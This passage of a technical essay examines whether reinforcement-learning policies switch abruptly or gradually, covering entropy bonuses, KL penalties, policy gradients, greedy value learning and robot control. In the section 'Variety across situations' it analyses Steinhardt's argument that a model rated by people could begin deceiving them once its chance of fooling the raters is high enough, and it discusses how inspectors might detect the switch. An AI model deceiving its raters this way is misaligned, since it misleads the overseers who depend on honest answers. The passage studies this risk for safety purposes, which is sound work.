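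### A bonus for randomness

The usual measure of randomness is entropy. If the courier takes the shortcut with probability s, the entropy of the choice is

H(s) = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s),

which is zero when s is 0 or 1 and highest, at about 0.69, when s is one half. Suppose the courier receives α times this entropy on top of the ordinary payoff. If g is the payoff gap between the shortcut and the safe road, the courier now chooses s to maximise sg + αH(s). The slope of this expression in s is g − α ln(s/(1 − s)), which is zero at

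s = 1/(1 + e^(−g/α)).

With more than two options, each option's probability is proportional to e^(payoff/α). This rule is the softmax, and α is its temperature. The table gives the share of trips on which the courier takes the shortcut.

| Success rate q | α = 0 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 42% |
| 0.90 | 0% | 0.7% | 38% | 49% |
| 0.92 | 100% | 99.8% | 65% | 51% |
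| 1 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 62% |

For the share to go from 10% to 90%, the odds s/(1 − s) must rise from 1/9 to 9. The gap must therefore rise from −2.2α to 2.2α, a range of about 4.4α. The courier's gap grows by 5.5 for each unit of q, so reliability must rise by 8 percentage points at α = 0.1 and by less than one point at α = 0.01.

A high temperature lowers the average payoff. At α = 1, even a courier who never fails takes the safe road on 38% of trips and gives up an average of 0.19 per trip. Xu warns of a similar problem in language models, which may give a noticeable probability to subtly wrong text if its reward is close to that of the best text.

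Randomness also produces attempts at the shortcut before they are worthwhile. At q = 0.85 and α = 0.1, about 37 of 1,000 trips would use the shortcut, and five or six of those would fail. At α = 0.01, none of 1,000 trips would use it, because the chance of taking it on any trip is below one in a trillion.

The jump disappears because the bonus makes the courier's objective strictly concave in s, as congestion on the shortcut did. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) gives another way to understand this. It proves that the best policy under such a bonus is also a best policy for an ordinary maximiser with a different reward. An imaginary adversary picks that reward to hurt the agent, but is penalised for moving it away from the real one. For the courier, the adversary's reward makes the two roads equally good, so any mixture is optimal. As q changes,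 the adversary adjusts the reward to keep them equally good.

### Continuous but not gradual

Over many steps, the courier's payoff gap becomes a gap between action values. If the agent gets an entropy bonus at every step, the Bellman equation replaces the largest action value in the next state with α ln Σ e^(Q/α), which is slightly larger than the maximum and changes smoothly when two actions swap rank.

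Xu proves that if no reward changes by more than r, the policy in any state changes by at most

r/(2α(1 − γ)).

Total variation distance measures the change, and for two actions it equals the change in the probability of either one. The proof combines two bounds. Action values change by at most r/(1 − γ), the same bound as without the bonus, and under the softmax the probability changes by at most 1/(2α) times the change in action values.

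At α = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 5,000 times the change in reward. A probability can't change by more than 1, so the bound rules out a complete reversal only if every reward changes by less than 0.0002.

Actual behaviour can be nearly this sensitive. Suppose an agent chooses once between two jobs that each pay a fixed wage at every step forever. With γ = 0.99, the difference in total discounted pay is 100 times the difference in wages. At α = 0.01, the agent picks the second job with probability 10% if its wage is 0.00022 lower than the first job's, and with probability 90% if it is 0.00022 higher. If the wages are about 1, a wage change of less than 0.05% is therefore enough to move the probability from 10% to 90%.

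Xu's bound covers changes in reward, but changes in ability can have similar effects. Suppose an agent chooses between the 20-step plan with a prize of 10 and a sure reward of 1, with an entropy bonus at temperature α = 0.1 on that choice. The probability of starting the plan rises from 10% to 90% as reliability per step rises from 0.88 to 0.90. If the plan has 100 steps, the same rise in probability takes an increase in reliability of less than half a percentage point. The temperature sets the width of the slope in units of payoff, but the width in units of ability also depends on how fast the payoff gap grows as ability improves.

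### A penalty for leaving the starting policy

Developers who train a language model with reinforcement learning usually start from a model that already writes well. To keep the trained policy π close to this reference policy, they can subtract β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)),

which is zero if the two policies are the same and grows as they separate. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that this penalty amounts to an entropy bonus plus a bonus for options that the reference policy favours. If the reference policy gives every option the same probability, only the entropy bonus affects the choice.

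The best policy gives each option a probability proportional to

π_ref(a) · e^(r(a)/β).

*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) proves this by rewriting the objective as a constant minus β times the KL divergence from that policy. KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest where the divergence is zero.

With two options, the odds of choosing one over the other are the starting odds times e^(g/β), so the penalty moves the switch as well as smoothing it. An option with a starting probability of 0.001, or odds of 1 to 999, reaches 50% only when e^(g/β) is 999. At β = 0.1, that requires a payoff gap g of about 0.69. The probability still rises from 10% to 90% over a range about 4.4β wide, but that range now runs from a gap of 0.47 to 0.91.

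| Starting probability | Gap needed for 50% at β = 0.1 | Gap needed for 50% at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.022 |
| 0.001 | 0.69 | 0.069 |
| 0.000001 | 1.38 | 0.138 |

The courier's gap never exceeds 0.5, so a large β can keep the shortcut rare even when it is fully reliable. If the courier starts out using the shortcut on one trip in a thousand and β is 0.1, the shortcut's share of trips is only 13% at q = 1. At β = 0.01, the share passes 50% at q of about 0.922, slightly later than without the penalty, and almost all of the change happens within one percentage point of reliability. A strong penalty can therefore permanently suppress a profitable option, while a weak one delays the switch but leaves it steep.

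At a tie, the factor e^(g/β) equals 1, so the agent keeps its starting odds. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) points out that lowering β therefore doesn't make a rare solution more likely relative to a common one that earns the same reward. It proposes raising the reward of good but rare solutions to make up for their low starting probability. For the option that starts at 0.001, an extra reward of 0.69 at β = 0.1 would move the switch point back to a gap of zero.

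### When every correct answer earns the same

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and any other earns 0, a policy that always gives the same correct answer earns the maximum, and so does one that spreads its probability over all the correct answers. Dymetman (2026) explains in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that this leaves infinitely many optimal policies and no reason to prefer any of them. Adding a KL penalty leaves exactly one. As the penalty's weight β shrinks towards zero, this policy approaches the reference policy with the wrong answers removed. If the reference policy gives one correct answer twice the probability of another, the limiting policy does too.

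Dymetman also derives a formula for the pass rate μ, the probability that the trained policy answers correctly. If the reference policy's pass rate is A, then

μ/(1 − μ) = e^(1/β) · A/(1 − A).

Under the two-option rule with a gap of 1, a developer who wants a 90% pass rate needs a β of 0.23 if the starting rate is 10%, and 0.45 if it is 50%. If the starting rate is 90%, β must be infinite, which leaves the model unchanged. The same β can therefore allow a large change in one model and a small change in another.

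The formula also shows how a better starting model can lead to a sudden improvement after training. At β = 0.1, a model that starts with a pass rate of one in a million reaches a pass rate of only 2% after training. One that starts at one in 100,000 reaches 18%, one in 10,000 reaches 69%, and one in 1,000 reaches 96%. Someone who tried each model a hundred times before training would probably see no correct answer from any of them.

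Real training may not reach the policy in the formula. Dymetman trained a tiny model to write three tokens from a vocabulary of three, with a reward of 1 if the first and last tokens matched. Each token depended only on the one before, so the model could not represent the ideal policy. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout, and at β = 0.1, it put 97% on one of them.

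Dymetman argues that a small β drives a limited model towards such concentrated policies because they pass most reliably. But this objective does not favour the last step of the collapse. The model could have copied its first token twice, which would have let it spread its probability over all three repeated sequences, pass every time and stay closer to the reference policy. The training path must therefore be part of the explanation. Dymetman saw a similar collapse in a model that could represent the ideal policy, and attributes it to the strong pull towards a higher pass rate early in training.

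### How much smoothing do developers use?

With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, no two answers can differ by more than 1. The range from 10% to 90% covers 0.44 of that difference at β = 0.1 but only 0.0044 at β = 0.001. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) reports a β of 0.1 for almost all its applications and 0.01 for algorithm engineering. *AGPO* (2026) compared 0.001, 0.0005 and zero on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and zero worked best by a small margin. On one set of problems, the model solved 77.2% at the first attempt with no penalty and 76.3% with a β of 0.001. (Such values are comparable only if the rewards are on the same scale, because doubling both the rewards and β leaves the best policy unchanged.)

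*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* recommends the KL penalty as protection against collapse onto a few answers, while *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* attributes the collapse to it. The first paper proves that, at any β above zero, the penalised policy gives every option some probability if the reference policy does. That probability can be tiny, though. At β = 0.001, if one answer scores 0.1 less than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is the ratio under the reference policy divided by e¹⁰⁰, a number with 44 digits. The second paper concludes that a β this low leaves effectively one solution.

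A large β has the opposite problem. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tried values from 0.001 to 0.3 on a small model. At 0.3, the model kept producing varied solutions on one task and still performed well. On another task, it found a correct answer within eight attempts only 21% of the time, compared with 82% for a method that replays correct solutions from earlier in training. With a pass-or-fail reward, a β of 0.3 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by at most 28, so a probability that starts at 1% can't rise above about 22%.

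Entropy bonuses in practice can be small too. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes how entropy often fell rapidly in early experiments training a reasoning model. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy higher than 0.001 did and gave better test results. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a growing body of research in which entropy falls to very low levels during this kind of training. Models with such low entropy have little randomness left to smooth a switch.

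Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how training without a KL penalty steepens behaviour. They built a puzzle in which a key normally opens a chest four times in five. Sometimes the lock has changed, and then only a hammer works. They first trained small language models on games by a player who switches to the hammer with a probability equal to the chance that the lock has changed. If locks change 5% of the time, that chance is 21% after the key fails once and 57% after it fails twice. Someone who only wants to win should switch once that chance passes about 44%.

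Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Afterwards, the figures were 10% and 77%. Behaviour had moved towards the abrupt rule but had not reached it, perhaps partly because training ended too soon.

### Variety across situations

The courier's payoffs match the ratings in an argument about deception that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt made in 2023. Suppose people rate a model's answers from 1 to 7. A good honest answer gets 6. A starkly deceptive one, such as an answer with invented facts, gets 6.5 if the raters miss the deception and 1 if they catch it. Deception then pays only above the courier's threshold of 10/11, or about 91%. Steinhardt concluded that it might appear suddenly, just as the courier starts using the shortcut on every trip between success rates of 0.90 and 0.92. (Steinhardt counts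 an answer as deceptive if it misleads the raters and earns at least as much reward as doing the task properly, whether or not the model intends to mislead.)

Steinhardt also noted that deception is easier on some questions than others, so a model would deceive only on those where its success rate is above 91%. As its ability grows, more questions cross that threshold, and the overall rate of deception rises more smoothly, though it could still rise fast.

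Suppose the success rates for different questions are spread evenly within 0.1 of the average. At an average of 0.80, no questions are above the threshold. At 0.85, about 20% are, and at 0.90, about 45% are. Each percentage point of ability adds about 5 percentage points of deception. If the rates are instead spread evenly within 0.02 of the average, each point of ability adds about 25 percentage points of deception, and the full rise from 0% to 100% takes 4 points of ability. On any single question, the model still jumps from never deceiving to always deceiving.

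This smoothing happens only if the model can distinguish easy questions from hard ones. If it can use only its average success rate, the payoff gap is the same for every question, so its choice changes on all of them at once.

When questions vary, the model attempts deception early, but most of its attempts succeed. At an average success rate of 0.85, it deceives only on questions where its success rate is between 0.91 and 0.95, so about 93% of its attempts succeed. A courier with a temperature of 0.1 and the same average success rate takes the shortcut less often than the model deceives, but 15% of the courier's attempts fail. Researchers who hope to learn from failed deception therefore get more failures per attempt from randomness in the model's choices than from variety in the questions.

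The stakes can vary as well. If raters take off only one point when they catch a mild exaggeration, giving it 5 instead of 1, exaggerating raises the expected score whenever its success rate is above two thirds. A model may therefore exaggerate long before it invents facts.

A graph of the overall rate can't show whether the smoothness comes from randomness in each choice or from differences among the cases being averaged. Economists have long known that people who always pick their favourite option, but differ in their tastes, can produce exactly the shares a softmax predicts. A simple test is to repeat one question many times. A model with a high temperature will sometimes deceive and sometimes not, while a strict maximiser will do the same thing every time.

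Different situations can also flip together if the model learns one habit that covers them all. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested nine rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool, in a version of their puzzle where the training games rarely showed the switch. Of 210 training runs, 138 taught the model to switch tools on none of the rules, 53 on all nine, and only 19 on some of them. In one run, the model's probability of switching on one rule rose by 93 percentage points even though it never tried the alternative tool on that rule during training. It had learned to try the other tool whenever the usual one failed.

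### Limits on average use

A limit on average use can make a mixed policy optimal without any bonus for randomness, as the employer's limit on failed parcels showed, but it only makes the jump smaller. A single limit also affects very little of a large policy. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) cites Feinberg and Shwartz's result that, when an agent discounts the reward and the limited quantity at the same rate, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, and between only two actions. A courier following such a policy across a thousand road junctions would randomise at no more than one and follow a fixed rule at the rest. For long-run averages, *Reinforcement Learning* (2015) states that a policy under L limits needs to randomise in up to L states, assuming that no policy can divide the process into separate parts that the agent never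 leaves.

The right mixture can be hard to produce with rewards alone. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a guard who must spend at least a third of the time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible at a base between them. From the base, the guard can go to either region, and from a region, the guard can stay or return to base. Choosing each available move with probability one half is optimal and divides the time equally among the three places.

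No fixed weighting of rewards for the three places ensures that the guard learns this policy. With equal weights, every policy earns the same, so the guard has no reason to choose the right one, and with unequal weights it earns most by favouring some places over others. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead let the weights change during operation, so that the reward for a region rises while the guard neglects it. The guard then meets both requirements in the long run, but it does so by switching between policies that may each be abrupt.

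### A steep curve or a true break?

*Continuity Assumptions* argues that a steep curve is fundamentally different from a jump, even if the two look identical from a distance, because a developer who keeps testing a model for deception during training could notice a continuous rise and slow down or stop. One commenter on the post objects that a system could go continuously from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours, and that the continuity would help no one. A reply points out that the developer could still halt training partway if oversight were fast enough. Another commenter suggests that the distinction stops mattering in practice when the change happens faster than people can observe and respond.

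In the courier example, suppose q rises by one percentage point a month and an inspector checks the courier's route every three months. At a temperature of 0.1, the rise from 10% to 90% takes eight months, so the inspector sees at least two intermediate stages. At 0.01 it takes about 24 days, and the inspector has roughly a one in four chance of seeing any. At 0.001 it takes less than three days, and the chance is below 3%, though an inspector who came every day would still see the change in progress.

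More trips per inspection also help, because they can reveal a low rate of use before the main rise. But each tenfold increase in the number of trips extends the warning by only about 2.3α in payoff, or 0.42α in reliability. That gives the inspector about four more months of warning at a temperature of 0.1, and less than two more weeks at 0.01.

With a perfect maximiser on a single route, neither remedy works. However often the inspector comes and however many trips they watch, the courier never uses the shortcut at one inspection and always uses it at a later one. More frequent inspections only narrow down when the switch happened. The inspector could get earlier warning by checking routes with different success rates, since the courier would switch on some before others, or by testing the courier directly on the shortcut.

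## Does reinforcement learning reproduce the jump?

A courier who works out the better road before every trip switches to the shortcut as soon as the success rate passes 10/11, but one who drives by habit may keep taking the safe road even after practice has made the shortcut worth taking.

Reinforcement learning can produce either kind of courier. An agent that plans compares the expected payoffs of its options when it acts, so its behaviour jumps as soon as it has an accurate estimate of its own ability. A trained habit is a stored rule for choosing actions, and only further training changes it. If training ended when q was 0.85 and better tyres later raise q to 0.95, the courier's habit stays the same.

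Many agents fall in between. *NFQ2.0* (2025) describes a controller that swings a pole upright on a moving cart and balances it. A network stores an estimated penalty for each possible push, and the controller applies the push with the lowest estimate. When the researchers deleted the two strongest pushes without retraining the network, the controller swung the pole up less aggressively and balanced it as smoothly as before. It adapted at once because it compares its options when it acts. But if a new motor had changed what each push does, the stored estimates would have been wrong until the network learned new ones.

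A habit can also produce the jump. If a courier trains at many different success rates and knows the current one, training can teach the rule "take the shortcut when q is above 10/11". If better tyres then raise q past 10/11, the courier switches to the shortcut without further training.

### Unfinished training acts like a temperature

Suppose a habit takes the shortcut with probability s, and let Δ be the payoff gap. The average payoff is then the safe road's payoff plus sΔ. Policy gradient methods repeatedly adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises the average payoff fastest. The parameters here are one score for each road, and the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The shortcut's score minus the safe road's score is the log-odds of taking the shortcut, ln(s/(1 − s)).

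The natural policy gradient measures the size of an adjustment by how much it changes the probabilities, not the scores. If the payoffs are known exactly, it makes the log-odds grow at the constant rate ηΔ, where η is the learning rate. After training for a time T, the odds are

s/(1 − s) = (starting odds) · e^(ηTΔ).

This is the formula for a policy fully trained under a KL penalty, with the starting policy as the reference policy and β = 1/(ηT). If the courier starts with even odds, unfinished training therefore has the same effect as a temperature of 1/(ηT). If the shortcut starts out rare, unfinished training also delays the switch. At η = 1, training for 10 units of time delays it as much as a penalty with β = 0.1, and training for 100 units delays it as much as a penalty with β = 0.01.

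This temperature falls as training continues, unlike a fixed penalty coefficient β, so the slope at the indifference point gets steeper and approaches a jump.

The switch comes later if ability grows during training, because the log-odds then accumulate all the gaps the courier has met so far. Suppose the courier starts with even odds at q = 0.85, and q rises steadily. The gap is negative until q reaches 10/11, so training first pushes the courier away from the shortcut. Positive gaps must then undo this push. The odds are even again at q = 0.968, which is as far above 10/11 as 0.85 is below it, however fast the courier improves.

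If q rises by 0.001 per unit of time and η is 1, the shortcut's share falls to about one trip in 15,000 at q = 10/11. The habit switches late but still over a narrow range of ability, with the shortcut's share climbing from 10% to 90% between q = 0.961 and q = 0.975.

### Why rare actions take so long to catch on

The ordinary gradient treats equal changes in the scores as equally large. It raises the shortcut's score at the rate s(1 − s)Δ and lowers the safe road's score at the same rate, if η is 1. The log-odds therefore grow at 2s(1 − s)Δ. Since a small change in the log-odds changes s by s(1 − s) times as much,

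ds/dt = 2Δs²(1 − s)².

When s is small, this is roughly 2Δs², so an action with a small starting probability p takes about 1/(2pΔ) units of time to reach 50%. The table gives exact times for a gap of 0.1.

| Starting probability | Time to 50%, natural gradient | Time to 50%, ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 66 |
| 0.01 | 46 | 541 |
| 0.001 | 69 | 5,064 |
| 0.000001 | 138 | 5 million |

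(The two methods may use different learning rates, so it is the growth down each column that matters.)

Both times are inversely proportional to the gap, so a gap of 0.01 makes every entry ten times as large. Learning is slowest near the indifference point, and at an exact tie neither method changes the policy. Neither method adopts an action that starts with probability zero.

Real training has to estimate the gradient from the actions the agent tries, so the natural gradient's column is too optimistic for rare actions. In 10,000 attempts, an agent has a 1% chance of trying a one-in-a-million action at least once.

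The ordinary gradient can make a habit change suddenly even though ability and payoffs stay the same. With a gap of 0.1, an action that starts with probability 0.001 takes 4,998 units of time to reach 10%, but only 132 more to reach 90%. Someone watching the courier would see almost no change for most of the training, then a rapid switch.

Reinforcement learning can also make choices nearly jump as ability varies. Suppose many couriers with slightly different success rates, q, each train for 5,000 units of time, all starting with a 0.001 probability of taking the shortcut. By the end, those with q below 0.9272 use it on fewer than 10% of trips, and those with q above 0.9278 use it on more than 90%. Slow learning moves the switch from 0.909 to about 0.9275 but barely smooths it. In practice, chance differences between training runs would blur the boundary.

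*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows how much the initial policy can matter with three actions. In one run, the best action started with a probability of 5%, a worse one with 1% and the third with 94%. After 100 iterations, the policy was close to optimal. Swapping the 5% and the 1% made the policy move towards the worse action first, and it took more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it.

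Training eventually reaches the best action under suitable conditions. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that, for repeated choices among actions with random payoffs, the expected shortfall from the best payoff after t steps is at most C/t. C is inversely proportional to Δ² and also grows if the best action's probability ever becomes small. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves that training also reaches the best action in some cases where actions share parameters, at any constant learning rate.

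When the two roads' payoffs are nearly tied, the courier loses little by learning slowly, because the shortfall cannot exceed the gap between those payoffs. The delay matters much more to the garden owner, whose plants survive for as long as the courier stays on the safe road out of habit.

### Language models that get no signal

The same slowness affects language models. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou et al., 2024) proves that the expected gradient for a prompt is small if the model's answers to it all earn nearly the same reward. Its norm is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the reward raised to the power 2/3. This bound doesn't depend on the average reward, so a model can be stuck giving uniformly bad answers.

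For a choice between two options with fixed payoffs, the standard deviation is Δ√(s(1 − s)). It is small when the options have nearly equal payoffs or when the model rarely picks one of them. These are the two cases in which the courier learns slowly.

Razin and colleagues looked for such prompts in seven text-generation datasets, using the small pretrained models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three datasets contained many prompts whose answers scored badly and varied little in reward, and reinforcement learning hardly improved the answers to these prompts. On a question-answering dataset, the correlation between a prompt's initial spread of rewards and the size of its later change in reward was 0.48 under reinforcement learning and 0.05 when the model learned from example answers.

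Raising the learning rate or temperature did not solve the problem, nor did adding an entropy bonus. A short phase of training on example answers before reinforcement learning worked better. On some datasets, examples for 1% of the prompts were enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached with examples for all of them.

The two-action model suggests why just a few demonstrations help. If they raise a good answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.1, the ordinary gradient takes 66 units of time to raise it to 0.5, instead of 5,064. A model that seemed unable to learn a behaviour can then adopt it quickly.

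### Settling on the wrong corner

Training can also change the policy too quickly. In *The Cliff of Overcommitment with Policy Gradient Step Sizes*, Jordan, Neumann and colleagues (2024) trained agents in a small square world with a nearby goal worth 1 and a distant goal worth 10. Each move reduced the reward by 0.01. They tried 800 random step sizes, which set how far each update moves the policy.

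Agents with step sizes below the best one learned more slowly but were likely to find a good policy, although some agents with neural networks failed even at small step sizes, which Jordan and colleagues could not fully explain. Agents became much less likely to succeed when the step size was above the best one. Large steps made the policy nearly deterministic before the agent had explored enough, and many agents then kept repeating poor behaviour. An agent that always makes the same choice has therefore not necessarily found the best one.

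Performance can also fall suddenly during training. *Cliff Diving* (Sullivan, Terry and colleagues, 2022) maps how expected reward changes with a policy's parameters in 27 widely used environments. Many had frequent "cliffs", where a short move in the direction of the policy gradient sharply lowered the reward. The training algorithm A2C often went over these cliffs, while PPO avoided them. An agent loses reward when it goes over a cliff, whereas a maximiser that switches between options when they tie loses nothing.

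### Agents that act on estimated values

An agent can estimate the value of each action instead of adjusting probabilities directly. If it then takes the action with the highest estimate, it is acting greedily. When the top two actions have nearly equal values, a small error in the estimates can change which one it takes.

Suppose each of many couriers makes 100 test trips by the shortcut and then always takes whichever road looks better. The shortcut looks better if at most 9 of the 100 trips fail.

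| True success rate q | Couriers who choose the shortcut |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 6% |
| 0.90 | 45% |
| 0.92 | 72% |
| 0.95 | 97% |

The share of couriers who choose the shortcut rises gradually with the success rate, although each courier uses only one road. More testing makes the rise steeper. After 10,000 test trips each, about 0.1% of couriers with a success rate of 0.90 would choose the shortcut, compared with nearly all of those with a rate of 0.92.

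If a greedy courier learns only from ordinary trips, a few early failures can make the shortcut look bad, so the courier stops using it and never corrects the estimate. Many learning algorithms therefore act ε-greedily, picking a random action with a small probability ε and acting greedily otherwise. An ε-greedy policy still jumps when two estimates swap rank, though the jump is slightly smaller.

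### Greedy learners that never settle

If an agent faces too many situations to store a value for each, it must use an approximation that treats similar situations alike. Its policy can then keep switching forever.

*Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) gives an example with two paths. The left path gives a reward of −1 on its first stretch and +1 on its second, for a total of 0. The right path gives −1 and then +3, for a total of 2. The agent can't tell the start of either path from the middle of the other, so it stores one value for each pair of places that look alike.

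If the agent always goes left, it learns that the start of the left path is worth 0 and the middle is worth 1. The start of the right path looks like the middle of the left one, so it also seems to be worth 1, and the agent switches to the right. There it learns that the start is worth 2 and the middle is worth 3. The start of the left path looks like the middle of the right one, so it now seems to be worth 3, and the agent switches back. It keeps alternating, although neither the payoffs nor its ability change.

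If the left path gives a reward of 1 and then −1, its total is still 0, but the agent ends up on the left path whichever path it tries first. The algorithm then settles on the worse policy.

Geoffrey Gordon reported such oscillation in 1996 for SARSA, an algorithm that updates an action's estimated value from the reward received and the estimated value of the next action taken. He later proved, in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, that the stored numbers at least stay within a bounded region if the approximation is linear. Under each greedy policy, the updates move the numbers towards a resting point specific to that policy, and there are only finitely many such policies. Gordon admitted that the bound was too loose to be much use in practice.

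De Farias and van Roy (2001), in *On the existence of fixed points for approximate value iteration*, showed that a related algorithm may have no resting point under greedy choice, but always has at least one under a suitable randomised rule such as the softmax. Perkins and Precup, in *A Convergent Form of Approximate Policy Iteration*, proved that a version of SARSA converges to a single policy from any start. Their proof requires the agent to give every action some minimum probability and to change its policy only slightly when its estimates change slightly. It does not establish how small those policy changes must be, or how good the final policy is.

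The two-path example shows why these limits matter. Suppose the agent uses the softmax and goes right with probability ρ. The start of the left path then seems to be worth 3ρ, and the start of the right path 1 + ρ. These values are equal when ρ is one half, and the softmax then chooses each path half the time, so this policy is a resting point at every temperature. But the agent settles there only if its temperature is above 0.5. Below that, each correction overshoots by more than the last, until the agent swings between mostly left and mostly right. Even if it settles, it earns 1 on average, half what it would earn by always going right.

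*Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* (Gopalan and Thoppe, 2022) later explained the oscillation in more detail. It divides the space of stored numbers into regions that each have one greedy policy. With a linear approximation, these regions are cones, like the cones of objectives for which one farm plan is best. Where two regions meet, the updates in each can push the numbers into the other. The numbers then slide along the boundary while the policy keeps switching between two rules.

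Gopalan and Thoppe also ran a version of the DQN algorithm three times from the same starting point on a problem with two states and two actions. The approximation could represent the optimal values exactly. One run found the optimal policy, one settled on a worse policy, and one oscillated between two worse policies.

Other results describe how fast learning approaches its final region. *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche, 2022) gives a rate for a version of SARSA. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) gives one for Q-learning, which updates towards the best next action instead of the one taken. This result relies on a softmax with an adaptive temperature. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (2025) also adds a softmax so that the policy varies smoothly with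 the estimates. The algorithm converged in a simulation without the softmax, but the paper leaves the proof for ε-greedy policies to future work.

### Constant switching in deep networks

Neural networks make the switching much more frequent. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) trained two kinds of agent on 15 Atari games. A single update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for one kind and 6% for the other. At these rates, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its greedy action in each state about a million times. Schaul and colleagues also asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000.

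Most of these changes don't improve the policy. In the game Pong, the greedy action still changed in about 5% of states per update after the score had stopped improving. Small payoff gaps are part of the reason, because a method that widens the gaps between estimated action values substantially reduced the switching. The neural network also contributes, since the switching fell sharply when Schaul and colleagues replaced deep learning with a linear approximation. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) reports that changes in estimated values cause changes in the policy, and vice versa.

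The constant switching can help an agent explore. In many games, agents still learned well without deliberate random actions after the opening phase of training. When Schaul and colleagues also made the agents act on an older copy of the network, which removed much of the switching, performance often collapsed.

Such switching makes it harder to detect a jump caused by a difference in ability. If two agents of slightly different ability act differently in a tenth of states, one extra training update could explain the difference. A fairer test would compare the average behaviour of many training snapshots at each level of ability.

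### Robots trained to use only extremes

Learned control offers the most direct evidence that trained agents end at corners. Seyde and colleagues compared two types of policy on simulated robots. The usual type draws each action from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over a continuous range. The other allows only the two extremes of each control, such as full torque in either direction.

The experiments used four learning algorithms (PPO, SAC, MPO and DreamerV2) on tasks such as swinging up a pole, spinning an object with a finger, and making two-legged and four-legged robots walk or run. Policies restricted to extreme actions generally performed about as well as Gaussian ones, with some exceptions, including SAC on the pole tasks and DreamerV2 on the finger task.

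In several tasks, the Gaussian policies also learned to use mostly extreme actions, though they could have chosen moderate ones. To check that the restricted agents weren't succeeding only because extreme actions improve exploration, Seyde and colleagues trained new agents to imitate a trained Gaussian policy. The new agents limited to extremes did about as well as the new Gaussian agents on every task except the humanoid's.

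Penalties on effort changed the results much as control theory predicts. In one pole task with such a penalty, the Gaussian policy used extreme actions to swing the pole up and near-zero actions to balance it. The restricted policy could also balance the pole, but it kept using full effort and incurring the penalty. On the walking robots, penalties made the Gaussian policy's actions smaller and smoother but sometimes lowered its score on the original task.

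Penalties can also stop an agent from learning. Seyde and colleagues subtracted half the average squared action from the reward in tasks where the agent earned nothing until it was doing fairly well. The Gaussian agents learned to save effort by hardly moving, and scored about zero. The restricted agents couldn't save effort, so they kept exploring and solved the tasks.

Later papers examined whether finer control helps. *Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning* found that Q-learning with only extreme actions could match leading methods that use continuous actions. *Growing Q-Networks* (2024) starts with coarse actions and adds finer ones during training. *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker, 2026) compared a method of this kind with several others, including MPO restricted to extreme actions. The table gives average scores out of 1,000 at the end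 of training.

| Task | MPO, extremes only | Growing Q-Networks, 2 to 9 settings | SGQN, 3 to 9 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 648 | 603 | 788 |
| Fish Swim | 485 | 561 | 715 |
| Hopper Hop | 203 | 174 | 257 |
| Quadruped Walk | 812 | 739 | 924 |
| Reacher Easy | 959 | 966 | 962 |
| Reacher Hard | 943 | 953 | 951 |
| Walker Run | 738 | 585 | 713 |
| Walker Walk | 967 | 948 | 957 |

Using only extreme actions gave the best results on both Walker tasks and nearly the best on both Reacher tasks. SGQN did clearly better on the other four tasks, but finer control may not be the reason, because the methods also learn differently. For example, SGQN updated its network eight times as often as the Growing Q-Networks runs did.

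Nooranbakht and colleagues also found that the estimated values of a control's nine settings typically differed by only 0.5% to 2.9%. These figures average over many states, so the gaps within a single state could be larger. Even so, near-ties are probably common in such tasks, because each action lasts only a fraction of a second and the next can largely correct it.

These experiments show that trained agents often end at corners, but not that they move abruptly from one corner to another as ability grows. The cart driver also used only extremes, yet making the cart slightly stronger changed the switching time only slightly. A robot can produce a moderate force by switching rapidly between full power in opposite directions, because its body smooths out the changes. The share of time it spends at each extreme can then vary gradually, although every action is a corner. Testing whether behaviour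 jumps with ability would require training agents at closely spaced levels of ability on both sides of a known tie and comparing what they do.

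## What happens in experiments that vary ability or reward?

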